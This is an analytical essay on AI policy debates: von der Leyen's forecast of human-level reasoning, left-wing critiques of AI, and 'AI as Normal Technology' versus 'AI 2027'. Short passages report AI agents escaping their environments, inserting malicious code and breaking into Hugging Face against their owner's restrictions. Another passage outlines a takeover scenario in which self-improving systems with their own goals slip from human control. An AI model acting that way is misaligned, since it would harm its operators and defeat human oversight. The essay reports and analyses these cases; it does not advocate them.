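Of the fears about AI, the fear that it will escape human control depends the most on continued progress. In most accounts, AI would have to become far more capable to cause human extinction. One exception is Zeng Yi's worry that people will let today's AI make decisions about nuclear weapons. Some candidates raised the subject. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, wanted to ban superintelligence, though he tied AI mainly to jobs and affordability. An ad in Montana showed the safety researcher Paul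 Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction.

Voters also talked about losing control, but they usually didn't mean AI disobeying its owners. Mamo said that the people he met weren't angry about any specific thing AI had done, but felt that the world was "spinning faster" and slipping out of their control. Someone can feel that way about an economy run by a few rich companies without ever having thought about whether AI will obey.

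## Von der Leyen's forecast and the scientists who asked her to retract it

Few politicians put a date on what they expect from AI, but in May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission (the European Union's executive), said that AI would approach human reasoning the following year. More than 200 scientists and scholars have since asked her to retract the statement. They were right that she had poor evidence for it, but it is harder to say whether it was false, because that depends on what "approach human reasoning" means.

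### One line in a budget speech

Von der Leyen's forecast was a small part of an argument about the EU budget. The EU plans its spending seven years at a time, and in her *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (2025), she complained that officials had assigned 90% of the current budget in advance. When that budget was negotiated, she said, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050", but the Commission now expected this "already next year". She added that nobody could tell where innovation would lead by the end of the next budget, then turned to floods and heatwaves.

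Von der Leyen's case for a flexible budget barely depends on the forecast. If expectations about AI can shift by more than twenty years within one budget, the EU should keep some money free whichever expectation turns out to be right. If AI disappointed, for example, the EU might want to spend the money on something else. The forecast is also slightly at odds with her point that innovation is unpredictable.

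The statement grew stronger as other people repeated it. A post on the forum LessWrong sensibly read it as a general shift toward earlier dates, but was titled *President of European Commission expects human level AI*. The columnist Jason Walsh wrote in *Politicians like experts, AI has visionaries, and that's a problem* (2025) that she had said AI would "reach" human levels of reasoning. She had said "approach", which is much weaker, and much of the dispute depends on the difference.

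### The Commission's evidence

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, filed a freedom of information request asking for the basis of the statement. *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* (Combs, 2025) reports that the Commission eventually cited remarks by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. All three executives benefit when people expect AI to improve. Their views are also not really independent, since Nvidia's sales depend on how much AI companies spend on computing.

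The Commission could have asked people with less at stake. Its Scientific Advice Mechanism, which collects independent advice from scientists nominated by Europe's academies, had advised it on the use of AI in research (ALLEA's *We Need a New European Institute for AI in Science*). In 2023, von der Leyen herself had called for an expert panel on AI like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reports on climate science (VOV World's *EU chief wants global expert panel on AI*). Such a panel might not have agreed on a date, but it could have told her how widely experts disagree.

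Independent panels can have conflicts of interest too. In 2024, ICCL urged the Commission to scrutinize candidates for the scientific panel under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, because AI companies had invested heavily in academia. ICCL also complained to the European Ombudsman that a Commission reply to a document request included at least one link generated with ChatGPT. The Commission answered that staff use AI under clear guidelines and "there is always human oversight", according to RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT*.

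### The open letter

ICCL published the open letter on November 10, 2025, with 73 signatures from Europe, the UK and North America, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025). Two of the people behind the letter, Shrishak and Birhane, wrote in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (2025) that it had more than 200 signatures a week later. The signatories work in fields including computer science, cognitive science, psychology, ethics and sociology.

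The scientists called von der Leyen's statement "unscientific and inaccurate". A Czech blog post, *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025), quotes them dismissing the executives' remarks as "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology". They argued that by repeating such remarks without independent verification, von der Leyen had damaged Europe's credibility as a source of scientific knowledge and helped to inflate a speculative bubble.

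In its announcement, *Scientists call on the President of the European Commission to retract AI*, ICCL also objects to von der Leyen's priorities. It lists harms that people already face from AI, such as discrimination, privacy violations, and psychological and environmental damage, and accuses her of promoting hype that serves the companies instead of dealing with those harms. Besides a retraction, the signatories wanted the Commission to evaluate marketing claims diligently and seek impartial scientific evidence.

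The Commission defended the claim by weakening it. A spokesperson told RTÉ (*Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*) that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI the following year, only saying that "progress is moving faster than older forecasts suggested". This weaker claim is easier to support and is enough for the budget argument. But "we expect this to happen already next year" is a prediction on any ordinary reading, and the spokesperson did not explain what "this" meant if not human-level AI.

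### Policy made on speculation

Kris Shrishak, a senior fellow at ICCL, and Abeba Birhane, who leads the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, argue that von der Leyen's statement was not an isolated slip. Their best evidence is the AI Continent plan, in which the Commission expects the next generation of models to bring "a leap in capabilities, towards Artificial General Intelligence". A forecast in an official plan matters more than one in a speech because officials may spend money based on it.

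Their other examples are weaker. They criticize an "AI first" policy under which organizations consider AI as a possible solution whenever they make strategic decisions. That policy assumes that today's AI is often useful, which is different from expecting it to improve. They also estimate that GPT@EC, the Commission's own AI tool, cost about €7 million over three years, and note that the cloud contracts behind it cost nearly €200 million between 2020 and 2024. But most of those payments came before the speech, and cloud contracts cover much besides AI.

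Data centers are a larger cost. Shrishak and Birhane point out that the EU wants to triple its data center capacity within five to seven years, although data centers already used 22% of Ireland's electricity in 2024. The plan depends on at least a forecast of demand for AI, and if demand fell short, Europe could be left with expensive buildings it didn't need.

Chatham House, a London think tank on international affairs, had made the charge of ideology before the letter, in a 2023 paper. The paper criticized governments for defining AI as technology that can do whatever ordinarily requires human intelligence. It called this notion "ideological, rather than technical", because the notion leads officials to make policy for systems that may not exist for years, if ever. The paper noted that some governments even assumed as a matter of policy that AI would keep improving until it matched or exceeded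 people.

The paper argued that AI had advanced through unpredictable "springs" and "winters", so breakthroughs might be "right around the corner" or a long way off. This is a good argument against planning for only one future, and it doesn't support confident predictions that progress will stall.

Chatham House also objected that governments give AI's expected benefits the same weight as its known harms. One national strategy, for instance, listed the potential of algorithms used in bail and sentencing decisions alongside their implications for human rights, though the evidence of harm was much stronger than the evidence of benefit. The paper recommended giving AI's failures more weight than its successes when deciding whether it is ready for use. That is sensible for a judge choosing software, but it makes for poor forecasts. The paper counted it as a failure that companies had not yet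 deployed self-driving vehicles at scale, but driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities.

### What a speaker's interests can prove

The argument from commercial interest is partly right. If a chief executive would predict human-level AI whether or not it was coming, the prediction gives listeners no information. That is a reason to ignore the prediction, but not to believe the opposite.

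Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will approach human reasoning within a year. If executives would predict it nine times in ten whether or not it was true, their prediction should leave that person's estimate at 20%. If they would predict it nine times in ten when it was true and six times in ten when it was false, the estimate should rise to about 27%. It should fall only if executives are more likely to make the prediction when it is false. Executives know some things that outsiders don't, because they see their companies' models before release.

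So the signatories' complaint about sources supports the word "unscientific" but not the word "inaccurate", which needed evidence about AI. According to CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract "unscientific" AI claims*, they stressed that no empirical data supported predictions of imminent human-level reasoning. That was too strong, because METR's time horizon measurements were already public. These don't show that AI reasons like a person, but they were relevant data from a group that doesn't sell AI models, and the Commission would have done better to cite them.

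The phrase "profit-motive and ideology" also combines two different accusations. Someone who only wants to make money could repeat the forecast without believing it, while someone with an ideology believes it and might keep saying it even when it is bad for business.

In September 2026, four days before von der Leyen's annual State of the Union address, Amodei published an essay urging AI labs to slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities, and Altman and Elon Musk backed him. A call for a slowdown is hard to explain as marketing for AI. David Sacks's theory that Anthropic wants rules that hurt its competitors could explain it, but if critics attribute both optimism and warnings to self-interest, then self-interest no longer helps anyone tell which statements are true.

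In the address, von der Leyen adopted Amodei's phrase "pace the frontier" and promised to bring the main AI labs together to discuss it. "If the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too," she said, as Soares and Jahangir (2026) report in *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech*. Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute complained that she had copied Amodei's rhetoric "almost wholesale".

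The people developing the technology disagreed with one another. *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had argued the day before that competition already gives labs a reason to build safely. A politician who defers to chief executives therefore still needs an independent way to choose which ones to believe. Nicole Lemke of the think tank interface told Soares and Jahangir that the ability to evaluate AI systems comes from expertise at the frontier, which Europe needs even if it doesn't try to build the largest models.

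### Did AI approach human reasoning in 2026?

Von der Leyen's deadline has almost arrived. Her statement could mean at least four things, and AI's record gives a different verdict on each.

| Meaning of "approach human reasoning" | AI's record by late 2026 | Verdict on the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Solving difficult problems in mathematics and programming about as well as people | Better than nearly everyone at some kinds | True, if anything too cautious |
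| Doing the reasoning that an ordinary office job requires | Can finish some week-long technical tasks, but fell short of an employee's standard on Epoch AI's real tasks | Arguable |
| Matching skilled people across most intellectual work | Still uneven, with weak judgment | False if "approach" means "reach" |
| Understanding things as people do | Disputed, and test scores can't settle it | Impossible to check |

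Even scientists with no AI product to sell now describe machines as producing reasoning, in the narrowest sense of the word. In June 2026, Leiden University (2026) quoted Robbert Dijkgraaf, a theoretical physicist and former Dutch education minister, as saying that "automated proof generation and machine-generated reasoning" were transforming mathematics. Dijkgraaf was endorsing a declaration on the use of AI in the field, and he wanted shared standards to protect its deeper purpose, which includes understanding and judgment. Machines can evidently produce reasoning that mathematicians have to take seriously, but this doesn't settle whether the machines understand any of it.

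Some signatories, especially the cognitive scientists, may have cared about that last question. Chatham House likewise denied in 2023 that AI could grasp concepts, adapt to new information or tell truth from untruth as people do. If reasoning requires all of this, no benchmark result would show whether von der Leyen was right.

The ordinary-job meaning is probably closest to what the audience at a budget conference would have understood. On that meaning, her statement holds up better than the scientists suggested, though this depends heavily on the word "approach".

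Her other date, 2050, is also questionable. Some surveys of AI researchers have given dates near 2050, but for machines that outperform people at every task, a far higher bar than approaching human reasoning. If she had such surveys in mind, part of the shift from 2050 to 2026 came from comparing two different achievements.

### The same questions for both sides

Von der Leyen gave a clear date but didn't say what result would show she was wrong, so the Commission could defend her statement after almost any outcome. The signatories complained that the executives' claims lacked "empirical evidence and formal proof", but nobody can formally prove a forecast about technology, including a forecast that it will stall.

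The signatories are more independent than von der Leyen's sources. Few of them stand to make a fortune if AI disappoints, though researchers who study AI's present harms have some interest in where governments direct attention and money. In 2025, von der Leyen relied on people who sell AI. She quoted them again in 2026, but she also cited evidence beyond their opinions, including recent incidents in which AI agents had escaped their environments and inserted malicious code.

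In the 2026 address, she also announced new limits on children's access to online services, which are expected to cover AI chatbots. Talk of advanced AI didn't prevent action on this present harm, but one speech isn't enough to tell whether it generally distracts from such harms.

Neither side has shown clearly whether it revises its views. Von der Leyen presented the move from 2050 to 2026 as an update, but when critics challenged the new date, the Commission reinterpreted it and did not say what it now expected. The signatories called her statement inaccurate more than a year before the end of 2026, when it could be fully checked. They could now say which abilities they expected AI to still lack, and whether it has since acquired any.

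## The dispute over whether the left dismisses AI

The scientists who wrote to von der Leyen thought she expected too much of AI. In February 2026, the writer Dan Kagan-Kans complained that left-wing intellectuals underestimate it. His essay in Transformer, *The left is missing out on AI*, accuses them of dismissing AI as a trick and leaving the debate about its future to the right. He was right that many of them rely on a poor argument about what AI can do, but much of what the left says about jobs, ownership and surveillance doesn't depend on it.

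### Kagan-Kans's charge

Kagan-Kans criticizes the autocomplete view, which holds that a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) only picks a statistically likely next word, has no idea what words refer to, and so can't amount to much. He quotes versions of it from The Nation, The New Republic, The New York Review of Books and n+1, and from a social media post with more than 70,000 likes. The quotations show that the view is easy to find, but not how many people on the left hold it. A historian replied in the essay's comments that humanities scholars worry less about whether AI works than about students who rely on it before they have learned the basics.

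Kagan-Kans traces the view to Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. In 2021 she and three co-authors called language models "stochastic parrots", which repeat likely sequences of words without understanding them. He also suggests that academics are skeptical because researchers who expect rapid progress tend to leave for companies, which have more computing power, and because peer review is so slow that papers often describe outdated models. He thinks this sorting of researchers has probably made the industry too optimistic as well as academia too skeptical. If so, a reader who stopped listening to professors and turned to company researchers would still get a biased view.

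His most provocative comparison is between the autocomplete view and climate denial. Carbon dioxide makes up only 0.04% of the atmosphere, but it matters because it absorbs infrared radiation in ways that nitrogen and oxygen can't. Likewise, "just predicts the next word" sounds trivial, but predicting well is demanding. He is right that a simple description of a mechanism doesn't show how large its effects are. But the comparison is unfair because the evidence for climate change is much stronger. Climate scientists can calculate from physics roughly how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide will cause, while nobody has a comparable theory of how capable AI will be in 2030. A person who doubts that AI will keep improving quickly is doubting that a trend will continue, which is much more reasonable than rejecting established science.

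Kagan-Kans makes an exception for elected politicians, naming Bernie Sanders and Alex Bores. Bores told him that constituents come to him worried about what AI can do, not dismissing it. On the right, Kagan-Kans finds that nearly everyone agrees the technology is real, whether they want to speed it up or, like Steve Bannon, stop it. Trump's hoax post seven months later fits this description, since he denied that AI was dangerous but not that it was powerful.

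He expects the left's attitude to hurt it, because whoever takes up a big problem first sets the terms of the debate, and people who think AI is fake have no reason to plan for a basic income or a treaty. He also cites a survey in which 44% of Republican political consultants used AI for work every day, against 28% of Democratic ones. That gap is weak evidence of what either group believes, because a consultant can use a chatbot daily and still think it is just autocomplete.

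### What Bender's argument establishes

Bender's reasoning is more careful than the popular versions. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) define the *form* of language as anything observable about it, such as marks on a page. They define *meaning* as a relation M between forms and something outside language. M is a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is an intention that a speaker can use e to communicate. To understand e is to work out i. They argue that a model trained only on text can't learn which pairs belong to M, because the text contains a vast number of expressions but no intentions. If two peoples wrote exactly the same sentences but meant different things by them, a model trained on the sentences alone couldn't tell the two languages apart.

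Bender and Koller illustrate this with a hyper-intelligent octopus that taps an underwater telegraph cable between two stranded English speakers, A and B. It has never seen their islands, but it learns to predict B's replies, then cuts the cable and impersonates B. Small talk goes well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", and A accepts this because A assumes the words mean something. Then a bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, and the octopus can't help.

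One can accept that the octopus doesn't understand English and still doubt that A would ever find out. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) changes the story so that the humans might never notice the switch, and concludes that the octopus's messages would still have no meaning of their own. This version of the argument doesn't depend on how well the octopus performs, so no improvement in AI could refute it, but it also gives no information about what AI can do. An octopus that nobody could detect would be as useful and as dangerous to A as one that understood her.

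Bender and Koller predicted that a system trained only on form would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test". Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, likewise takes them to mean that harder questions would necessarily expose it. Bender and Koller tried the bear question on GPT-2, a model from 2019, which answered, "You're not going to get away with this!" Chatbots now give sensible answers to questions like that. They also pick up many things that a speaker leaves unsaid, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). If someone's only praise for a colleague is that he is always on time, a model can infer that the speaker may not think much of him. That looks very much like working out the speaker's intent (i) from the expression (e). A defender could reply that the tests still aren't sensitive enough, but unless somebody says how sensitive a test has to be,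 the prediction can't be proved wrong.

The argument also doesn't fully apply to current systems. Bender and Koller defined a language model as one trained only to predict text, and allowed that such models might become components of a system that understands. Companies now also train models on which answers people prefer and on working through problems step by step. In another of the paper's thought experiments, a model has read every well-formed Java program on GitHub but has never seen one run. Bender and Koller define the meaning of a Java program as the relation between its inputs and its outputs. Many current models can run the code they write. An agent that runs a program, checks the result and rewrites the code until it works is observing that relation, so by their definition it has access to the program's meaning.

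Text may also contain more information about the world than the octopus story suggests. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes a mapping from a language model's representations of words to a vision model's representations of images, accurate enough to retrieve the right visual concept from the text. This suggests that the octopus could have something like a map of the islands without the place names, which is much more than a list of likely replies. The result doesn't refute Bender and Koller, because the link to the world still comes from a second model that has seen pictures.

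*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) probably offers the best answer to the autocomplete view. It argues that the key question is whether learning from patterns gave a system more sophisticated abilities, not whether the system learned that way. This allows for positions between full understanding and mere parroting, and experiments can help answer the question.

Bender's position has changed little. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an article from January 2026, she writes that the term "AI" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. She argues that systems that fold proteins, play chess, translate and chat are separate and purpose-built, and that grouping them together creates the illusion of one thing that can learn flexibly. She is right that a facial recognition system has little to do with a chatbot. But a single chatbot can now translate, write software and do advanced mathematics,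 so the flexibility isn't only an effect of the label.

### The con and the bubble

In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and Hanna, a sociologist and former Google researcher, write more about power than about meaning. They argue that companies use hype to justify taking people's data, watching them, and replacing meaningful work with jobs that treat people like machines. The book opens with a Senate forum in late 2023 at which Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, asked the guests for their p(doom), the probability that machines will kill everyone. The answers ranged from 0 to 90%. Bender and Hanna call such estimates fantasy and think the estimates let powerful people imagine themselves as heroes while ignoring real victims.

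Robert Williams is one of those victims. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested him in front of his two young daughters because a facial recognition system had matched his driver's license photo to footage of a thief. The police held another Detroit resident, Porcha Woodruff, for eleven hours on similar evidence when she was eight months pregnant. These cases are a strong argument for regulating police use of AI, and that argument requires no forecast, but they don't show that extinction is unlikely. The forum guests' estimates ranged from 0 to 90%, which shows that they knew very little about the risk, not that it is small.

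Bender and Hanna also predict that AI won't replace most people's jobs but will make them "a lot shittier". Kirkus Reviews notes that they see some useful but modest applications for machine learning, such as spell-checking. Bender told KQED that when people ask whether students who avoid AI will get left behind, she often responds by asking where everybody is going. A computer science student in 2026 could give a fairly specific answer, since AI already writes most of the code at the leading labs.

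Cory Doctorow, a science fiction writer and digital rights activist, gave a more detailed theory of the hype in *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Criticizing AI*, a speech he published on his blog, Pluralistic, in December 2025. Investors pay more for a company they expect to grow. By his figures, they value Amazon at 36 times its earnings and Target, which has stopped growing, at 10 times. If investors decided that Amazon had stopped growing and valued it like Target, its stock would fall about 72% even if its earnings stayed the same. Doctorow argues that companies that already dominate their markets therefore need a new growth story every few years, and have moved from cryptocurrency to the metaverse to AI. The AI story is that it will replace workers, and that employers and AI companies will split the saved wages.

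The theory explains why a company such as Google or Meta might exaggerate. It works less well for OpenAI and Anthropic, which were never mature monopolies looking for something new. Like the complaint about von der Leyen's sources, it gives a reason to distrust the companies but doesn't show that AI fails to work. It also leaves out the fact that AI labs' revenues have been growing five- to tenfold a year, as Kagan-Kans points out.

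Doctorow is more convincing about how employers will use AI. A hospital could have AI check its radiologists' work, so that they read 98 X-rays a day instead of 100 and miss fewer tumors. Doctorow, who has cancer, would be delighted. But he expects vendors to pitch hospitals on firing nine in ten radiologists and having the rest approve the AI's diagnoses at superhuman speed and take the blame for its mistakes. He calls a person who assists a machine in this way a *reverse centaur*. The danger doesn't depend on rapid progress. It would fade only if the AI became so reliable that nobody needed to check it, and then the remaining radiologists could lose their jobs too.

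Doctorow's forecasts are easier to attack. He says that the bubble will burst and most of the large models will disappear, leaving cheap chips and small programs that people can run on their laptops. He had already called AI a bubble in December 2023, in *What Kind of Bubble is AI?* (Doctorow, 2023). Three years later it had not burst, but he gave no date, so he could still turn out to be right. The magazine n+1 made a riskier forecast in fall 2025, that AI's pace of improvement, "already slowing with the release of GPT-5, will stall". That forecast was wrong. Kagan-Kans notes that three much stronger models came out within weeks, and Epoch AI's index of capabilities reached a new record a year later. A stock market crash wouldn't make the forecast right, because investors can lose large sums on a technology that keeps improving.

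Doctorow's claim that "AI can't do your job" has held up better than his reason for it. Epoch AI's office tasks showed that even the best models of autumn 2026 fell short of an employee's standard. His reason is that AI is "just a word guessing program" whose mistakes look statistically the same as working code. For example, a model may follow the usual naming pattern and call on a code library that doesn't exist, and hackers can then create a malicious library with that name. Agents that test their own code now catch many mistakes, but they might well miss this one, since the malicious library could do what the program needs while also stealing data.

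He dismisses AI safety by saying that expecting a bigger language model to become sentient is like breeding faster horses and expecting one to give birth to a locomotive. But an AI can do harm without being sentient. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 only needed to be capable and persistent.

### The replies to Kagan-Kans

Technology writer Brian Merchant replied in *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*. He points out that polls show Americans are more worried than enthusiastic about AI, that local coalitions have often stopped data centers, and that the public cheered the actors and screenwriters who struck in 2023 partly to keep executives from using AI against them. He credits left-wing and liberal critics with much of this, and suspects that people who accuse the left of ignorance want to change the subject. Local votes on data centers in November later supported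 his argument. But he and Kagan-Kans are largely answering different questions, since a movement can win over the public and still be wrong about what AI will be able to do. Merchant himself doesn't hold the crudest version of the autocomplete view. He said in a Carnegie Endowment interview that he would not call AI useless and that there was little dispute that it can write code.

The angriest reply was Gita Jackson's *The Left Doesn't Hate Technology, We Hate Being Exploited*, in Aftermath. Jackson defends the autocomplete view, arguing that a machine that does a simple calculation billions of times is still doing a simple calculation. Each step is indeed simple, but that doesn't settle what the whole system can do, just as knowing what one brain cell does doesn't show whether a person can play chess. Jackson also points out that AI often miscounts the letters in "strawberry". Unlike Bender's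 argument in principle, this objection would not apply to a better model that counted correctly. Jackson is right, though, that Kagan-Kans gave no evidence that prediction forces a model to build representations of the world, although he could have cited some.

The rest of Jackson's article is mostly about whether AI benefits people, rather than how it works. Jackson writes that leftists love high-speed rail and mRNA vaccines, and that they judge a technology by whether it improves their lives and livelihoods. After a decade as a writer in a shrinking industry, Jackson thinks AI has so far improved neither for anyone who isn't getting rich from it. That goes too far, since some programmers clearly enjoy using AI, as even Doctorow says. But people can apply Jackson's test every year without making a forecast.

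Catherine Bracy of TechEquity, which leads a California coalition of more than 40 left-leaning groups, mostly sides with the critics. She argues in *The Critics are Right* that whether AGI is near "doesn't really matter", at least politically, because AI is already changing society. But she thinks dismissing AI is a liability, since nobody can build a political story around a technology they have called unimportant. She also thinks the left talks too much about corporate power and "algorithmic bias", while the right talks about children, relationships and the dignity of work. In her view, the left owes much of its recent success to how badly the industry has behaved. If so, Merchant's evidence is weaker than it looks, because the industry could start behaving better.

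Bracy's own position depends on some further progress in AI, though not rapid progress. She wants a program that deals with what AI "could be" as well as what it is now, and she ends by warning that AI systems are "only getting more powerful".

The conservative columnist Ross Douthat made a similar complaint at around the same time, without mentioning Kagan-Kans. In his New York Times column *The left need sharper AI politics*, he describes left-wing talk about AI as "a collection of irritable mental gestures". He is puzzled by people who call AI essentially useless but also warn that fascists and plutocrats will use it to oppress everyone. Kagan-Kans likewise finds it strange that the left expects bosses to replace workers with something that can't do the work.

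An AI system can work badly and still do harm. The system that identified Robert Williams was useless for finding the thief, but the police trusted it and arrested him. An employer can also fire people because of a sales pitch and discover afterwards that the product doesn't work. In *The AI Boom Is a Corporate Project. It Can Be Disrupted*, a podcast interview with Merchant, Hayes asks what happens when a technology "doesn't have to work particularly well to remake the world". The weakness of that position is that the situation it describes is usually temporary. An employer who fires radiologists for an AI that misses tumors will eventually face lawsuits, and either rehire people or buy a better AI.

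Eryk Salvaggio, another critic of the industry, shows that the left can drop the claim that AI isn't improving and lose very little. His *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI* (2026) begins by stating that AI is advancing, and he expects both more hype and "true advances". He keeps the parrot image but has a different worry. AI agents now produce software faster than anyone can review it, so mistakes accumulate unnoticed until, for example, a government program wrongly denies a retiree benefits. That worry grows more serious as AI improves, because people check a tool less carefully once they trust it.

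### When a forecast matters

Kagan-Kans wants the left to take seriously what AI may become, while most of his opponents are asking people to take seriously what companies are already doing with it. A union can demand a say in how an employer uses AI, and a city can stop its police from arresting people based solely on a computer's output, without anyone having a view on what AI will be like in 2030. Calling such people unserious because they decline to predict rapid progress is a mistake.

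But many of the writers Kagan-Kans quotes forecast that AI will stay bad, which is different from refusing to forecast. That forecast is risky even for someone who cares only about surveillance. A better facial recognition system would not have led the police to Williams, but it could be used to track everybody in Detroit. Critics who object only to the technology's mistakes would then have no objection left, while those who object to the police having that much power would have a stronger case.

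Plans for jobs also depend on a forecast of AI progress. Douthat asks whether the left wants to preserve human work or to tax the wealth that AI creates and give people an income. If AI remains a flawed assistant, protecting jobs is fairly cheap, because employers need most of the workers anyway. If it can do most office work within ten years, protecting every job becomes very expensive, and a public share in AI companies becomes worth much more. A union negotiating a two-year contract can put off that choice, but a party writing a pension law can't, and it would do better to plan for both outcomes than to assume that AI is a bubble that will burst.

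By September 2026, The Nation, one of the four magazines Kagan-Kans had criticized, had published *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026). Futrelle compares the summer's incidents to cockroaches, since anyone who sees one probably has an infestation. He notes that the agents behind the Hugging Face attack sounded thrilled in their messages, but adds that they can't feel excitement and didn't show superhuman intelligence. He relies far more on what AI had just done than on any forecast. His article doesn't mean that the magazine's other writers have changed their minds.

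In June, Doctorow (2026) repeated in *Cory Doctorow on the Right — and Wrong — Way to Criticize AI*, an interview with the socialist magazine Jacobin, that what a machine does matters "way less" than whom it does it for and whom it does it to. That is a good rule for delivery vans and radiology departments, but it is less helpful with the Hugging Face attack, in which the agents broke the restrictions of the company that owned them. A publicly owned lab with the same agents would have had the same problem.

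## AI as a normal technology, or AI that transforms society within years

Many of the left-wing writers whom Kagan-Kans criticized doubt that AI can do very much. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor don't share that doubt. They compare AI to electricity, but they expect it to take decades to change society. Their best-known opponents are Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and their colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025 and expect superintelligence to overturn society within years. The two sides disagree about how fast AI will improve, but they disagree even more about whether rapid improvement would change society quickly.

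### Four stages, each with its own speed

Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* with the Knight First Amendment Institute two weeks after *AI 2027* appeared. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control, and that institutions will help shape its effects. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word doesn't mean unimportant. They give no probabilities, but describe what they consider the median outcome.

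They divide the path from a new technique to a changed society into four stages:

- *Invention* produces new methods, such as large language models, that give AI new capabilities.
- *Innovation* turns those capabilities into products.
- *Adoption* is the decision by people and companies to use the products.
- *Diffusion* is the change in organizations, laws and habits that a technology needs before it pays off.

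Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, applies this to lawyers. A new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and the tool diffuses when law firms widely adopt it.

Better models don't remove the limits on the later stages. Developers often can't find out how a product fails until people use it for real work. This hardly matters in chess, where a computer can simulate the whole game and losing does no harm, so the program AlphaZero taught itself to play within hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better cars drove in more realistic conditions and collected better data for the next improvement. That took more than two decades because the cars had to be safe at every step.

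People are also slow to change how they work. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor note in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that nearly a year after ChatGPT gained reasoning models, fewer than 1% of its users tried one on any given day. Organizations can be slower still. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan compares AI to the electrification of factories, which brought benefits only after owners had reorganized production around electric motors.

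Slow adoption holds back innovation. Narayanan thinks AI has finished learning from the internet and now has to learn by doing, which is possible only in jobs that people give it.

If all this is right, faster research changes little. Suppose that a new kind of AI takes two years to invent, two more to turn into products, and fifteen for organizations to absorb. If invention became instant, the total would fall only from 19 years to 17.

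Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will affect society slowly "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly". They were puzzled when their essay gained readers after the disappointing release of GPT-5, because a weak model is no evidence for their view. Their position is consistent, but it also means that no model release, even a breakthrough, would be evidence against it, so any test has to look at what people do with AI.

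### How *AI 2027* gets around the slow stages

The authors of *AI 2027* don't need hospitals or law firms to move quickly, because in their scenario the most important users of AI are the labs that build it. Their argument is roughly this:

1. Labs use AI to write code and run experiments, until it can do AI research without people.
2. Automated researchers improve AI faster than people did, which sets off recursive self-improvement.
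3. The gains remove AI's remaining weaknesses, such as needing far more examples than a person to learn something, and produce superintelligence.
4. Governments and armed forces adopt the new systems, and the labs use them to clear other obstacles, for example by influencing officials to cut red tape.
5. If the systems turn out to have goals of their own, people lose control.

According to Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, the two accounts disagree about how AI will advance. In *AI 2027*, superintelligence develops in relative isolation in a research lab, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect progress to come from a long back-and-forth between research and use.

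The second step leads to an explosion only if AI gets better at research faster than the remaining research gets harder. Suppose AI doubles the speed of research in one year. If each further doubling takes half as long as the one before, five doublings take just under two years, and research then runs 32 times as fast. If each instead takes twice as long, five doublings take 31 years. AI helps improve AI in both cases, so we can't tell which one is real from evidence that it does so now.

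### The exchange

Alexander and his colleagues responded in summer 2025 with the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims. The first is that AI will spread slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor had looked at about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behavior, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most still ran on decades-old statistical methods. The AI Futures Project considers these examples outdated. While hospitals were deliberating over official tools, doctors started asking ChatGPT, and one study found that 76% of them used it for clinical decisions.

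Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such figures don't show what people do with AI. In a survey by the American Medical Association, a majority of doctors used it, but that includes transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. This is better evidence than a count of users, though data from 2024 is old for a field that changes as quickly as AI. The two sides also disagree about how fast AI is spreading now, which is discouraging because they could measure it.

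A stronger argument from the AI Futures Project is that the least cautious users set the pace. It gives the example of Grok, a chatbot on the social network X that began calling itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update. The company briefly took it down, but millions of people went on asking it for facts after it returned. Whether the least cautious users matter most depends on the forecast. A catastrophe might need only one careless or malicious user, but economic growth depends on hospitals, banks and governments, which are careful.

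In discussing limits on the speed of AI progress, the AI Futures Project points out that a teenager learns to drive in a few months, so driving doesn't inherently take two decades to learn. If AI learned from as few examples as people do, the long testing loop would be shorter. A reader who has taught people to ride motorcycles objected in the comments that beginners make the right counterintuitive movements without being shown, which suggests that they are reusing abilities they already had. AI might still acquire such abilities, but the comparison with a teenager doesn't show that it will do so soon.

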